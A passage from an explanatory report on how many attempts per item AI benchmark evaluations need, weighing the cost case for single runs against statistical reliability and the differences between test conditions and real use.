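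The Code has more legal weight than the other two documents, but only indirectly. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The NIST draft and the Network's guidance are advice, as are the statistical methods in AI 800-3.

The NIST draft and the Network's guidance leave the number of attempts to the evaluator, and the three qualities in the Code don't imply a number either. A universal figure would be hard to justify because the right number depends on the claim. Five straight passes are enough to show that a model's pass probability on an item is above 50%, but it takes 29 to show that it is above 90%. A minimum of two attempts per item would be easier to defend, since two is the fewest that can show whether results vary.

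### The case for a single run

Cost is the main reason to make only one attempt per item. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one for each combination of harness and reasoning effort, cost about $360,000 in total. Ten runs of each combination would have cost about $3.6 million. On FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt at each of 68 problems cost about $20,000, and the model tested solved two. Ten attempts at each problem would have cost about $200,000.

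Developers also test a model constantly while they train it. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?* explains that they compare many small changes to the training and check the model at intermediate stages, so the tests must run quickly and use little compute. It adds that the signal must be strong enough to distinguish from noise. A single run meets both conditions when a developer is looking for large effects or a steady trend over many stages of training, but it can't show that one small change raised the score by a point.

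Testers on a tight budget don't have to repeat every task. The plan by Cheng and colleagues repeats only a quarter of the tasks, which adds 25% to the cost. If new tasks are cheap, testers can add more of them instead of repeating attempts. A tester who can afford only one run can still publish the ordinary margin of error.

Supporters of single runs can also argue that one attempt with a simple prompt is a fair basis for comparison, because everyone can understand and copy the procedure and it gives developers fewer choices to exploit than a majority vote or a tuned scaffold. This is a good argument for keeping the prompt and tools the same, but it doesn't require a single attempt. An average over ten attempts is less noisy and still comparable with a single attempt. A simple prompt also doesn't guarantee a common standard, as the four libraries for GPQA Diamond show.

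Most people ask a chatbot a question once, which is a good reason to measure pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. But one run gives a noisy estimate of that probability, and averaging over several runs gives a more reliable one.

Many tests also differ from ordinary use. People usually reach a model through a product that adds a system message and often tools such as web search, and they can rephrase a question if the first answer looks wrong. Epoch AI sends its questions with no system message, which makes models easier to compare but is less like typical use. The Network recommends that a test of a customer-facing application use prompts, tasks and a style of interaction close to the real ones. To estimate how well the application will serve its customers, a tester should first copy those conditions and then make several attempts under them.
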